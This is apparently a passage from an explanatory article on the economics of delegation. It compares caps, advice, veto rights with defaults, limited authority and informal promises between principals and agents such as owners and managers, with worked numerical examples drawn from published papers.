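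A cap causes exactly this minimum disappointment in the lower states, so a lottery could not reduce it. The average of L is then r³/3, and the owner's loss is b² + r³/3 − br². This loss is smallest when r = 2b, which again gives a cap of 1 − b.

The argument requires the principal to know the odds. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) shows that when she does not, drawing the delegation set at random can be best.

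### Several decisions at once

A manager often decides on many projects, and the owner can then limit total spending instead of spending on each project. Suppose he builds ten plants in markets with independent demand, has a bias of 0.27 for each, and gets $50 million for all of them together. Because he would like every plant to be bigger by the same amount, he divides the fixed sum exactly as the owner would if she knew demand in all ten markets.

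She still loses something because total demand may turn out higher or lower than expected. But strong demand in some markets tends to offset weak demand in others, so her loss per plant is at most 1/120, or 0.0083, compared with 0.0467 if each plant had a separate cap. Capping the total works because the manager overvalues all ten plants equally. If he cared especially about the one in his home town, he would move money there.

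*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2025) describes Alexander Frankel's 2016 result that the principal should impose a single limit on a weighted sum of the actions if losses are quadratic, the bias is constant and the states are independent draws from the same normal distribution. With other distributions, such a limit brings her close to her ideal outcome as the number of decisions grows.

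Kleiner provides a test for whether a given rule, including one that uses chance, is best when there are several actions and states. He assumes that the agent's payoff from each action is linear in the state. Since the agent picks the best option available to him, his payoff is a convex function of the state, and it can't exceed what he would get with full discretion. Kleiner proves that every function with these two properties comes from some rule the principal could use, so she can search over these functions instead of over complicated rules. For permitted sets without gaps or dents, his test closely resembles Amador and Bagwell's conditions for an interval to be best. The test also helps a principal who has only two or three decisions to delegate, when linking them benefits her but doesn't bring her close to her ideal.

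### Restricting what the agent knows

A principal can also influence a decision by controlling what the agent learns, which economists call the persuasion problem. For example, a school decides how finely to grade its students, and employers then decide freely whom to hire. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2025), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, prove that under standard assumptions, restricting an agent's information and restricting his discretion are equivalent problems, so a solution to one translates into a solution to the other.

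The 2019 version of *Persuasion Meets Delegation* explains the link through a third problem, in which an agent must say yes or no to something whose quality he doesn't know. He may pick one test from a list, and each test shows only whether the quality is above a certain cutoff. Choosing a cutoff from the list is like choosing an action from a delegation set. The cutoffs also divide the possible qualities into brackets, and the agent would make the same yes-or-no decision if the principal told him which bracket the quality falls in.

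In the translation, actions and states swap roles. A range of permitted actions corresponds to a range of states that the principal reveals exactly. A gap in the permitted actions corresponds to a range of states that she groups together, as a school does when it gives the same grade to every mark between 60 and 70. The payoffs also have to change, so an owner can't expect the same manager to choose the same plants if she removes a cap and hides some market data instead. Kleiner finds that the equivalence doesn't hold when there are several actions and states.

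### Tariffs, monopolies and purchasing

Members of the World Trade Organization promise not to raise a tariff above an agreed ceiling, and many charge less than the ceiling allows. Amador and Bagwell explain both facts with delegation theory. The principal is the two governments negotiating the agreement together, and the agent is the importing government that later sets the tariff. During the negotiation, neither government knows how much pressure for protection the importing government will face from its own producers. The importing government will observe that pressure when it sets the tariff, but it will ignore the harm to the other country.

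In one of Amador and Bagwell's examples, the pressure is the weight that the importing government puts on its producers' profits. If every weight between 1 and 1.6 is equally likely, a government with no ceiling would choose tariffs between 0.05 and 0.14, on a scale where a tariff of 0.167 stops all trade. Their formula puts the best ceiling at about 0.094. It binds in the upper half of cases, and in the rest the government chooses a lower tariff. Actual tariffs are also well below their ceilings. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate by Antoine Bouët and David Laborde that world trade would fall by 9.9% if major economies raised their tariffs to the permitted maximum.

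Amador and Bagwell (2012) study governments that privately know how much they value tariff revenue. They find that greater uncertainty raises both the best tariff ceiling and the chance that the tariff will be below it, as in the owner's problem. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador 2019) applies the theory within a government, to the authority to negotiate tariffs under American legislation since 1934.

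A regulator faces a similar problem with a monopolist that knows its own costs. Suppose demand falls linearly with price, reaching zero at a price of 1, and the cost per unit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If the firm had to stay in business, a regulator who wanted the largest total gain for consumers and the firm would cap the price at the expected cost, 0.25. At that cap, a firm with a unit cost of 0.4 would lose 0.15 on every unit it sold.

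Amador and Bagwell (2021), in *Regulating a Monopolist With Uncertain Costs Without Transfers*, therefore let the firm shut down. They give conditions under which a price cap is still best, but the cap must now let the highest-cost firm that the regulator wants to keep in business break even. In the example, if there are no fixed costs, she would have to raise the cap to 0.5 to keep every possible firm in business. With fixed costs, she may do better to set a lower cap and accept that the firm will close if its costs are very high.

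When an agent buys on an organisation's behalf, it chooses what to offer the supplier. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) consider an organisation that buys through one of its divisions. The division knows how valuable the goods are but is too willing to spend, and only the supplier knows what they cost to produce. The division therefore offers the supplier a menu of quantities and prices. Thereze and Vaidya show that the organisation should let the division offer any menu it likes, up to a cap on expected spending. Under further assumptions about the supplier's costs, the organisation can simply set a maximum price for each quantity and leave the rest to the division, without inspecting the menus.

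## In which situations is advice better than delegation?

Asking for advice can be better than full delegation when one of the assumptions behind Dessein's ranking fails, such as when the principal has information of her own, lying hurts the agent, or the agent wants to act later than she does. Delegation within limits usually still does at least as well as advice, though it can do worse when lying hurts the agent. In all the cases below, the agent already has his information and the principal knows his bias. Separate problems arise when he has yet to do his research or she does not know his aims.

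### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the owner can't choose the size of the plant, only whether to build it. Building earns her θ − 0.5 and earns the manager θ − 0.4, where θ is the state, so he wants to build whenever θ is above 0.4, but she wants to build only when it is above 0.5. If every state from 0 to 1 is equally likely, she gains nothing on average by deciding alone. If she lets him decide, she gains 0.12 on average, close to the 0.125 she would gain if she knew the state.

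She gets the same 0.12 by asking for advice. He says "build" in states above 0.4, which average 0.7, so she builds. He says "don't build" in the rest, which average 0.2, so she doesn't. She knows he recommends a few plants she would reject, but she can't tell which ones, and with only two options she can't scale down his recommendation.

Garfagnini and colleagues show that this tie ends, and advice becomes better than delegation, when the manager's bias is large enough to make his advice uninformative. For example, suppose the owner wants to build only if the state is above 0.6, but the manager wants to build whenever it is above 0.1. When he recommends building, the state averages only 0.55, so she ignores him and gains nothing. If she delegated, she would lose 0.045. But she could also avoid that loss by forbidding him to build, so constrained delegation does as well as advice here.

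The tie between advice and delegation can also break when the principal has her own evidence. At a bank, for example, underwriters make the final decision on mortgages that a loan officer has already assessed, and the officer typically earns a reward for every completed loan. Garfagnini and colleagues work out an example in which the principal and the agent each see an independent score between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher for good projects. If the bank is the principal and the loan officer is the agent, a good loan is worth 80% more to the officer than to the bank, and without evidence the bank would be indifferent between accepting and rejecting a loan.

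| Arrangement | Chance of accepting a good loan minus chance of accepting a bad one |
|---|---|
| The officer decides | 0.459 |
| The bank decides on its own score | 0.500 |
| Advice with two possible reports | 0.594 |
| Advice with three possible reports | 0.600 |
| Delegation within limits fixed in advance | 0.605 |

Full delegation is the worst arrangement because it ignores the bank's own score. The bank could instead check its score first and delegate only the unclear cases, rejecting scores below 0.375, accepting scores above 0.875 and letting the officer decide the rest. This gives the same result as asking the officer for a yes-or-no recommendation. Advice is better than this partial delegation when the officer can also give a lukewarm report, which the bank can weigh against its own score.

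However, the bank does better still if it promises beforehand to let him decide whenever its score is between 0.29 and 0.75. These cases are weaker on average than the ones it would otherwise hand over, so he demands better evidence and accepts only loans he scores above 0.34, instead of 0.25. The bank sometimes has to act against its own judgement to keep this promise.

### When both sides have information about the right size

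Harris and Raviv (2005), in *Allocation of Decision-making Authority*, study a chief executive and a division manager who each know something about the most profitable investment. The manager's report to her is vague if she keeps the decision. Her report to him is also vague if she delegates, because she wants him to invest less. Harris and Raviv find that she is more likely to delegate when his information matters more, and less likely when hers does. Consistent with this, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2011), in *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms*, surveyed executives and found less delegation when the chief executive knows a project particularly well.

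Suppose the best size for the plant is the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The manager knows one part and the owner knows the other. *Delegation in Teams* (Arve and Honryo, 2025) gives formulas for such cases. The loss from vague talk depends on the gap between the two parties' aims and on how widely the hidden part can vary, but not on which of them is talking. With a bias of 0.1, the owner loses 0.031 to vague talk whether he advises her or she advises him. If she delegates, his bias adds another 0.01 to her loss. So when their information is equally important, she should keep the decision, however small the bias. At a bias of 0.1, delegation is better only if her part varies less than about 72% as much as his.

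A larger bias on the expert's side can make her more willing to delegate. If her part varies 0.8 times as much as his, she should keep the decision when his bias is 0.06 but hand it over when it is 0.08. Harris and Raviv explain that a larger bias makes his decisions worse, but it can also damage his reports to her more than her reports to him. In both cases, the better arrangement reduces her loss by only about 1%.

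A cap can make delegation better than advice even when both parts vary equally. Suppose the manager's bias is 0.1, and the owner sees her own part and sets the cap at that part plus 0.65. The manager works out her part from the cap, then builds the plant he wants if the cap allows it. The cap shrinks his largest plants just enough to offset his bias in the other cases, so the plant is the right size on average. As long as he interprets every cap this way, she has no reason to mislead him, because a false cap would make every plant too large or too small by the same extra amount. Her loss is about 0.020, compared with 0.031 from advice and 0.041 from full delegation.

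### An expert who knows only part of what matters

Both sides may also lack some relevant information. A manager may understand local demand, for example, but not know whether a competitor will leave the market. Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, find that such gaps in an expert's knowledge can make his advice worse or improve it, sometimes so much that he is fully honest. The result depends on what they call the effective bias. Even if the two parties' preferences are arbitrarily close, neither delegation nor advice is always better for the principal.

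People with the same aims may handle uncertainty differently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the competitor will leave, which would add ten million dollars to the right budget. The owner's loss grows with the square of the error, so she plans for the average and adds three million. The manager's loss is the size of the error, so he plans for the more likely case and adds nothing. They would want the same plant if they knew all the facts, but under uncertainty he wants one that costs three million less.

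The competitor adds 0.21 to the owner's loss under every arrangement. Apart from that, she loses 0.090 if she lets the manager decide, 0.083 if she decides alone and 0.058 if she asks for advice. Advice is therefore better than full delegation, even though the manager has no bias in the usual sense. If he also liked big plants enough to add three million to every budget, the two differences would cancel and he could tell her everything he knows.

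Here the owner needs a lower limit instead of a cap. If she requires him to spend at least six million, her loss falls to 0.054, slightly less than with advice.

### Disagreement that grows with the size of the change

Experts sometimes care only about the right response to a problem, while the person in charge (the principal) also bears the cost of changing course. *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe* (Deimen and Szalay, 2023) models this case. The expert wants a change of θ, which can be positive or negative and is zero on average. The principal wants a change of only aθ, where a is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests align. They agree when no change is needed. If a is 0.7 and the expert wants a change of 10, the principal wants a change of 7.

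Because they hardly disagree about small changes, the expert can report them very precisely. In the best equilibrium his reports divide the possible states into infinitely many intervals, which become ever shorter towards zero. His reports about extreme states stay vague. Under full delegation, the principal loses (1 − a)² times the variance of the state. When all states within a range are equally likely, her loss from advice is

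a²(1 − a)/(4 − a)

times the variance, which is smaller than the loss from delegation whenever a is below 0.8.

The result changes if extreme states are more likely. Deimen and Szalay compare distributions with the same variance, including the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. For the Laplace distribution, advice is better only when a is below 2/3. The expert's vagueness about extreme states now matters more, while the loss from delegation stays the same because it depends only on the variance. When a is 0.7, the principal's losses, as shares of the variance, are:

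| Distribution of the state | Advice | Full delegation | Delegation with a limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states in a range equally likely | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.026 |
| Laplace | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.061 |

Deimen and Szalay illustrate the problem with the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. BP directed the drilling, and its contractor Transocean carried it out and gave advice. Changes to the planned procedure caused delays that cost BP money, and BP was cautious about the changes Transocean proposed. The case fits the model's account of how advice fails in extreme situations, but a single accident can't show that Transocean would have decided better.

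Constrained delegation again does at least as well as advice. In the table's first row, the principal lets the expert make changes of up to 54% of the largest change he might want. In the second row, the limit is about 1.65 standard deviations in either direction.

### When lying is costly

A manager who inflates a forecast may have to spend time doctoring the figures, may risk a penalty if an audit exposes him, and may dislike lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds this to the uniform-quadratic example by subtracting k(m − θ)² from the manager's payoff when he claims that the state is m but it is really θ. When k is 1/4, a claim that is off by a given distance lowers his payoff a quarter as much as a plant that misses his ideal by the same distance.

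The manager still exaggerates, but the owner can now usually work out the truth. With a bias of 0.1 and k at 1/4, he claims a state of 0.85 when the true state is 0.5, and she correctly infers 0.5. If he honestly claimed 0.5, she would think the state was about 0.21. He therefore has to exaggerate, and pay for doing so, even though she isn't deceived. In states above 0.62 he makes the highest possible claim, so she can't tell these states apart and builds a plant of size 0.81.

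Her loss comes only from this group of states at the top. When k is 1/4, the group is at most 4b wide, so her loss is at most

(4b)³/12 = 16b³/3.

This is less than the b² she loses under full delegation whenever the bias is below 3/16. Kartik finds numerically that advice is also better at larger biases, for any k of at least 1/4. Dessein's argument that delegation is better when the bias is small therefore fails if lying is costly enough. But when lying costs are very small, the manager's claims bunch into intervals, much as in cheap talk.

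In these examples, advice is better than delegation even when the owner caps the manager's choice. With k at 1/4 and a bias of 0.1, the owner loses about 0.0045 with advice, 0.0087 with the best cap and 0.0100 with full delegation. At a bias of 0.2, she loses 0.021 with advice and 0.029 with the best cap. The owner benefits from the manager's reluctance to lie only if she asks him for a report, because a manager who just picks a plant from a permitted range makes no claim about demand.

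### Decisions about when to act

Many decisions are about timing. A plant manager who would have to move house may want a failing plant to close later than head office does, while a product manager may want an early launch. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) shows that advice works much better when the expert prefers to act late than when the expert prefers to act early, because the principal can postpone an action but can't go back and take it earlier.

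In a simple example, the best date is equally likely to be any time between one and two years from now, and losses are quadratic. Suppose the plant manager wants to close the plant an eighth of a year, or six weeks, too late. He can keep quiet until his own preferred date and then say "close it now". Head office realises that the best date passed six weeks ago, but waiting longer would only increase its loss, so it follows his advice. Since he gets his preferred date, he has no reason to lie.

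If he has said nothing after 22.5 months, head office knows that the best date lies between 21 and 24 months. It closes the plant at once, because 22.5 months is the average of the dates that remain possible. The outcome is the same as if head office had let him choose any date up to 22.5 months, which is the best delegation set, but head office doesn't have to promise anything. Grenadier and colleagues also show that he speaks up sooner if head office might learn the facts for itself, because he then has less to gain by waiting.

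The product manager who wants to launch six weeks early can't count on the same response. If he says "launch now" at his preferred date, head office realises that the best date is still six weeks away and waits. He expects this, so he would speak even earlier, and his advice becomes vague. In the main model of Grenadier and colleagues, talking repeatedly then works no better than talking once at the start.

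| What the manager wants | Loss from advice | Loss from full delegation | Loss from the best limit on dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| To act six weeks too late | 0.0130 | 0.0156 | 0.0130 |
| To act six weeks too early | 0.0365 | 0.0156 | 0.0130 |

When the product manager wants to launch too early, head office should therefore delegate if his bias is small. It can improve on full delegation by keeping the decision for the first 13.5 months and then handing it over, which rules out the earliest launches.

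## Can the principal keep a veto, and can she promise not to overrule?

The best cap works only if the owner doesn't overrule the manager when he stays below it, and she will usually want to. With a bias of 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, he builds his ideal plant in 80% of cases. Each time, she can infer the state from his choice and is tempted to cut the budget by a million dollars.

If she did this once, while he believed she wouldn't overrule him, her expected loss would fall from 0.0087 to 0.0007. But when he expects the cut, she is left with cheap talk, and her loss rises to 0.031.

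When the expert chooses the cap, the principal has no wish to overrule him, because the best cap equals the average of the states in which it binds. If she set a lower cap, she would want to build more than the cap whenever he reached it. Alonso and Matouschek point out that she never gains more than b² by overruling him under the best cap, which limits how strong her promise has to be.

### A veto with a fixed default

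Many principals can refuse a proposal but can't rewrite it. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) mentions school districts in Oregon and New York that must put their spending proposals to the voters. Legislatures sometimes bind themselves in the same way by adopting a closed rule, which Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel modelled in 1987. The full legislature can then pass or reject a committee's bill but not amend it. If it rejects the bill, a default applies, such as the existing law.

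Suppose the owner can only accept the manager's proposal or fall back on a default plan for a $4 million plant, which is 0.4 on the model's scale. The manager's bias is 0.1. In state 0.35 he wants a plant of 0.45, but if he proposed it honestly, she would infer the state and veto the proposal, because the default is closer to her ideal of 0.35. She accepts honest proposals only if they are below the default or at least 0.2 above it.

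The manager therefore becomes vague around the default. In the most informative equilibrium, he proposes his ideal plant in states below 0.3 and above 0.7, and she accepts. In between, the company builds only plants of size 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. For example, he proposes 0.6 in every state from 0.4 to 0.6. These states average 0.5, halfway between the proposal and the default, so she is just willing to accept.

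Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, describe every equilibrium of this game. In the most informative one, the owner's loss is

b² + 4b³/3,

provided the default lies between b and 1 − 3b. The second term is the cost of two gaps, each 2b wide, in the sizes the company builds. With a bias of 0.1 she loses 0.0113, compared with 0.0100 under full delegation. The veto hurts her by exactly as much as the best cap would help her.

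In another equilibrium, the principal also vetoes any plant larger than 0.9. Her gain from this only cancels her loss from the two gaps, so her total loss is b², the same as if she had delegated the decision.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* finds that a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme. For this result, Dessein had to rely on the most informative equilibrium known at the time, which Vijay Krishna and John Morgan had found. Lubensky and Schmidbauer prove that no other equilibrium is more informative.

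Gilligan and Krehbiel had studied a simpler equilibrium, with a single gap of 4b instead of two gaps of 2b. The loss from a gap grows with the cube of its width, so the single gap causes four times as much loss as the two together. With a bias of 0.2 and a default of 0.4, the owner loses 0.083 in the simpler equilibrium and 0.051 in the more informative one, compared with 0.061 if she asks for advice. Whether a closed rule is better than asking for advice can therefore depend on which equilibrium people reach, which theory alone doesn't settle.

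Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply the model to patients, who may refuse a treatment but can't prescribe one for themselves. A doctor who earns more from extra treatment will sometimes misstate the diagnosis so that the patient doesn't refuse. The patient suffers from both overtreatment and poor information, and the poor information can do more harm. Insurance helps in this model even if the patient doesn't mind risk. It lowers the price the patient pays for treatment, which brings the patient's wishes closer to the doctor's, so the doctor reports the diagnosis more honestly.

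### Why Marino's veto wins

Marino reaches the opposite conclusion from Dessein. In his model, the veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict if the threat of a veto makes the agent drop poor projects he would otherwise carry out, and if such projects are common enough.

The default is one explanation for the disagreement. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2005) restates Dessein's result as a cutoff, with full delegation better if the bias is at most a third of the distance between the default and the top of the range. If the top is 1 and the default is 0.4, the cutoff is 0.2. Above the cutoff, the veto can be better if the principal is not too risk-averse.

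Lubensky and Schmidbauer argue that the odds are crucial, and the example with a bias of 0.1 supports this. In states between 0.3 and 0.4, the veto helps the owner. The manager would like to build between 0.4 and 0.5 but settles for 0.4, so the owner's average loss in these states is a third of what it would be under full delegation. The veto hurts her in states between 0.4 and 0.7, where the manager proposes plants that are, on average, larger than even he wants.

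When all states are equally likely, the veto does more harm than good. But with the same default and bias, the veto is better if the states between 0.3 and 0.4 become more than three times as likely as those in each band of the same width up to 0.7. Marino's condition that poor projects be common enough works similarly. A veto is valuable when the right decision is often close to the default, on the side where the agent would overshoot the right decision.

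### Choosing the default

In these comparisons, the default is given. Mylovanov shows that if the principal can choose it, a veto can do as well as the best cap. To do so, the principal sets the default at the cap, which is 1 − b here.

With a bias of 0.1, the default is a plant of size 0.9, which is built unless the principal approves something else. In state 0.3, the manager proposes 0.4. She knows this overspends by a million, but a veto would mean overspending by six million, so she approves. If he proposes more than 0.9, she vetoes. He therefore has the same choices as under a cap of 0.9, and her expected loss is 0.0087, though she never promised to approve anything.

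The default must be unattractive to her in most states, and it must be her only alternative to the manager's proposal. If she could also build 0.5, she would do so whenever he proposed a size between 0.5 and 0.6, and he would stop making honest proposals in that range. Mylovanov proves that, of the sizes she wants him to be able to choose, she can keep only the largest for herself. This default becomes more extreme as the two agree more closely, and for a manager with a bias of 0.01 it is 0.99.

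More generally, a veto with a suitable default can reproduce the outcome of any delegation set, unless the agent wants more than the principal in low states and less in high ones, as a manager who dislikes extremes does. Even then, a veto can sometimes reproduce the best of these outcomes.

A veto game usually has many equilibria, so the parties may not reach the good one. But Lubensky and Schmidbauer find that in the uniform-quadratic example with a default of 1 − b, Mylovanov's equilibrium is the most informative and both sides do better in it than in any other, which makes it a natural one to expect.

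The harder problem in practice is sticking to the default after a veto. An owner who has just vetoed a proposal would often rather ask for another one than build the default $9 million plant. With Mylovanov's veto, she no longer has to promise not to overrule, but she does have to promise to accept the default if she overrules, and she may be tempted to break that promise too.

Still, a default is easier to write down than a list of permitted actions. Mylovanov quotes Justice Byron White's dissent in *INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto. White argued that without the veto, Congress would have to either write laws detailed enough to cover endless special circumstances or give up its lawmaking power to the agencies. Congress still attaches approval requirements to funding. A 2006 act provided $340 million for a system to track visitors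 and immigrants but held back $160 million until congressional committees approved a spending plan.

A right of approval can also protect the principal from liability. A member of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued an unofficial opinion that a company's product was unsafe. A competitor used the opinion to drive the company out of business, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable because the member had appeared to speak for it. The society then required opinions to have approval from someone who had not helped prepare them.

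A veto can be optimal even when the agent does not want more in higher states. In *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, Hu and Lei consider an agent who ranks the options the same way in every state. They find that a veto mechanism is optimal if the principal is more averse than the agent to risk among the options other than the status quo.

### Ruling out options in advance

A principal who can't promise to accept proposals may still be able to make some decisions impossible. In *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) study a principal who first chooses which options to keep, then hears the agent's advice and picks the remaining option she likes best. They call this limited authority.

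Their main example is university tenure. A university commits to either promoting or dismissing a lecturer, which rules out intermediate responses to the department's recommendation, such as raising the lecturer's pay without tenure or postponing the decision. If the university kept those options, it would use them to discount the department's enthusiasm, and the department would exaggerate more.

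With a bias of 0.1, the owner should keep five plant sizes: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For instance, the manager recommends 0.5 in states from 0.3 to 0.5. The owner would rather build 0.4, the average of these states, but she has ruled that size out. The nearest sizes left, 0.3 and 0.5, are equally good for her, so she follows his advice.

The sizes the principal keeps can be evenly spaced, 2b apart, whereas under ordinary advice each interval has to be 4b longer than the one before. With a bias of 0.01, she could keep as many as fifty sizes, compared with seven intervals under ordinary advice.

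Kolotilin and colleagues prove that limited authority is always better for the principal than informative cheap talk, even when the odds are not equal or losses are not quadratic. Suppose the owner starts with the two plants she would build on the manager's advice, 0.15 and 0.65, and raises the larger one slightly. Each plant was her best choice given his advice, so a tiny change in size barely hurts her. The manager now recommends the larger plant only in somewhat higher states, which helps her by more. She will still follow his advice because the smaller plant is a much worse fit when he recommends the larger one.

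The principal can sometimes do better with fewer options. With a bias of 0.2, she loses 0.043 if she keeps three sizes (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), but 0.039 if she keeps only two (0.29 and 0.71). To make three options credible, she has to space them so widely that the manager recommends the smallest in only a tenth of cases.

| Arrangement | What the owner must be able to promise | Loss with a bias of 0.1 | Loss with a bias of 0.2 |
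|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Nothing | 0.0308 | 0.0608 |
| Veto with a default of 0.4 | To make no counter-proposal | 0.0113 | 0.0507 |
| Limited authority | Not to use the sizes she has ruled out | 0.0113 | 0.0392 |
| Full delegation | Never to overrule | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| Best cap | Not to overrule below the cap | 0.0087 | 0.0293 |
| Veto with a default of 1 − b | To accept the default after a veto | 0.0087 | 0.0293 |

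For very small biases, the principal loses about 4b²/3 under limited authority, which is a third more than under full delegation but far less than the b/3 she loses with advice. Limited authority is better than full delegation at every bias above about 0.197. A principal who keeps the final decision can therefore get most of the benefit of delegating, as long as she can't fine-tune that decision.

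A promise to rule out certain decisions is often easier to keep than a promise not to overrule. In their 2012 version, Kolotilin and colleagues give the example of a factory owner who chooses an assembly line that cannot make some products. A financial company can likewise set up its software so that nobody can trade certain products at certain prices. It is hard to think of a similar mechanism that would stop a boss from changing her mind about a subordinate's recommendation.

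### Promises that no court enforces

In most firms, only her reputation binds the boss to a promise not to overrule. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. Subordinates' decision rights are, in their phrase, "loaned, not owned". A boss can still delegate informally if she would lose more in the future by breaking her word than she would gain now.

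Suppose a boss has promised not to overrule her subordinate, and he picks a project that will cost her $1 million. If she stops it, nobody will trust her promise again, and she will lose the $200,000 a year that delegation is worth to her. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth $2 million today, so she lets the project go ahead. At 25%, it is worth only $800,000, so she stops the project.

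Alonso and Matouschek apply this reasoning to the choice of a delegation set. An owner faces a new manager in each period, and each manager can see how she treated the earlier ones. If she overrules a manager after promising not to, all later managers give her only cheap talk. With a bias of 0.1, she gains at most 0.01 by overruling. She then does 0.0222 worse in every later period, which is the difference between her loss from advice and her loss from the best cap.

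Whether the principal keeps her promise not to overrule the expert depends on her discount factor, the value she puts today on one unit of payoff next period.

| Bias b | Most she can gain by overruling once | Loss in each later period | Lowest discount factor at which she keeps her promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0032 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0222 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0315 | 0.56 |
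| 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.0180 | 0.87 |

These requirements are modest when the manager is fairly loyal. Even an owner who thinks she has a 50% chance of being gone before the next decision can keep her promise to a manager with a bias of 0.1. But the calculation assumes that every decision matters equally. Informal delegation is weakest for the most important decisions, where the owner most wants to step in. If this year's plant matters ten times as much to her as each later one, she needs a discount factor of 0.82.

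If the owner can't credibly promise not to overrule the manager below a cap, she can instead offer a short menu of options, much as under limited authority. Alonso and Matouschek show that a menu is then the best she can do. In their example, a dean lets a department make two junior job offers or one senior offer, but not three junior offers, even if the junior candidates turn out to be unusually good.

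An even less patient owner may do better by giving up the decision permanently, for example by buying from an independent firm. In the 2007 version of their paper, Alonso and Matouschek find that outsourcing can be optimal only if the principal has little power to commit. Outsourcing gives her the full loss b², with no cap, but she can no longer overrule anyone.

Some bosses also enjoy making decisions for their own sake, which makes promises to delegate harder to keep. Dessein and Holden (2021) model hierarchies in which contracts can enforce neither decisions nor their delegation. They find that superiors hold on to too many decisions, especially at the top. The organisation's designer may do better to break it up by removing its top managers, even though subordinates' decisions are more biased.

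A boss can also promise too much. In Li, Matouschek and Powell's *The Burden of Past Promises* (2014), an owner trusts an employee to choose her preferred project when it is available, but she can't see whether it is. Over time the firm becomes rigid and its profits fall.

Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* illustrates this research with the Sears catalogue. The catalogue had once brought in much of the retailer's revenue, and Sears gave the division that produced it more power every year. By the early 1990s the catalogue was losing a great deal of money, and analysts had long urged Sears to spend on its stores instead. But the company's leaders could no longer overrule the division, even when they knew they should.

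## What if the agent must first gather the information?

So far the manager has known local demand from the start. If he has to find it out first, the owner's choice also affects how much he learns. Handing over the decision can make him work harder because she can no longer overrule him, but so can asking for his advice, if she will ignore it when he hasn't done enough research.

### When the boss can investigate too

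Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, both parties do research. Suppose the owner and the manager are looking for a site for the new plant. All sites look alike until someone investigates, and some would be disastrous, so neither would pick one blindly. The owner has probability E of learning what every site is worth, and the manager has probability e. Raising either probability takes effort.

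Her favourite site is worth B to her, and his is worth V to him. She expects αB if the company builds on his favourite, and he expects βV if it builds on hers. The shares α and β are at most 1 and measure how closely their interests agree.

Whoever has formal authority chooses their favourite site if their research succeeds, and otherwise accepts the other's proposal. A manager without formal authority therefore has real authority whenever he has learned about the sites and the owner has not.

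Each party works harder until a further small increase in the chance of learning costs as much as it brings in. The gain per unit of extra probability depends on who decides:

| Who decides | Owner's gain from learning | Manager's gain from learning |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | (1 − αe)B | (1 − E)V |
| Manager | (1 − e)B | (1 − βE)V |

If the owner decides, the manager's research matters only when she has learned nothing, which has probability 1 − E. If the manager decides, his research also matters when she has learned about the sites, because he can then build on his favourite site instead of hers. Delegation therefore makes him work harder. It also makes her work less, since her research matters only when his has failed. Her lower effort encourages him further.

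For example, let B and V both equal 1, and let research cost her E² and him 0.75e². Suppose there is a 50% chance that they have the same favourite site. If their favourites differ, each gets nothing from the other's. Then α and β are both 0.5.

| Chance of the same favourite | Who decides | Chance she learns | Chance he learns | Her payoff after research costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Owner | 40% | 40% | 0.360 |
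| 50% | Manager | 20% | 60% | 0.340 |
| 70% | Owner | 35% | 43% | 0.425 |
| 70% | Manager | 22% | 57% | 0.443 |

The manager works harder under delegation in both cases, but the owner gains only if he is likely enough to use what he learns in her interest. With these costs, she should delegate if the chance that they share a favourite is above about 59%.

The owner should keep decisions she is already well informed about, because the manager's initiative then adds little. Aghion and Tirole expect firms to keep control of their core activities for this reason. They also point out that the manager values authority, so the owner can pay him less if she lets him decide matters that he cares about and she doesn't.

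An owner who keeps formal authority loses real authority when she is too busy to investigate. Suppose the chance of a shared favourite is 50% and the cost of her research doubles to 2E². Her chance of becoming informed falls from 40% to 18%, while the expert's rises from 40% to 55%. His real authority rises from 24% of the time to 45%. His extra work makes up for most of her loss, so her payoff falls only from 0.36 to 0.34. If the chance of a shared favourite is 80%, the higher cost raises her payoff from 0.465 to 0.498.

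Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss should take on more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise. The last one she hires is worth the extra supervision only because the others work harder as a result. Just promising to check up on them less would not work, because she would have every reason to break the promise. Urgency also gives subordinates more real authority, since a boss who must decide quickly has less time to check their proposals.

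If the owner keeps formal authority, the manager may also withhold what he already knows. Suppose he has information that would make her research slightly easier. If he has the right to decide, he gains by sharing it, because she may find a good site when he finds none. If she has the right to decide, sharing it makes her more likely to overrule him. In the example, he then keeps quiet if the chance of a shared favourite is below about 38%.

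### An adviser who fears being ignored

In Aghion and Tirole's model, delegation encourages the manager to do research because a boss who keeps the decision may investigate for herself and make the manager's work useless. That reason doesn't apply if only one of them does research. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016) show in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* that advice can then produce more research than delegation.

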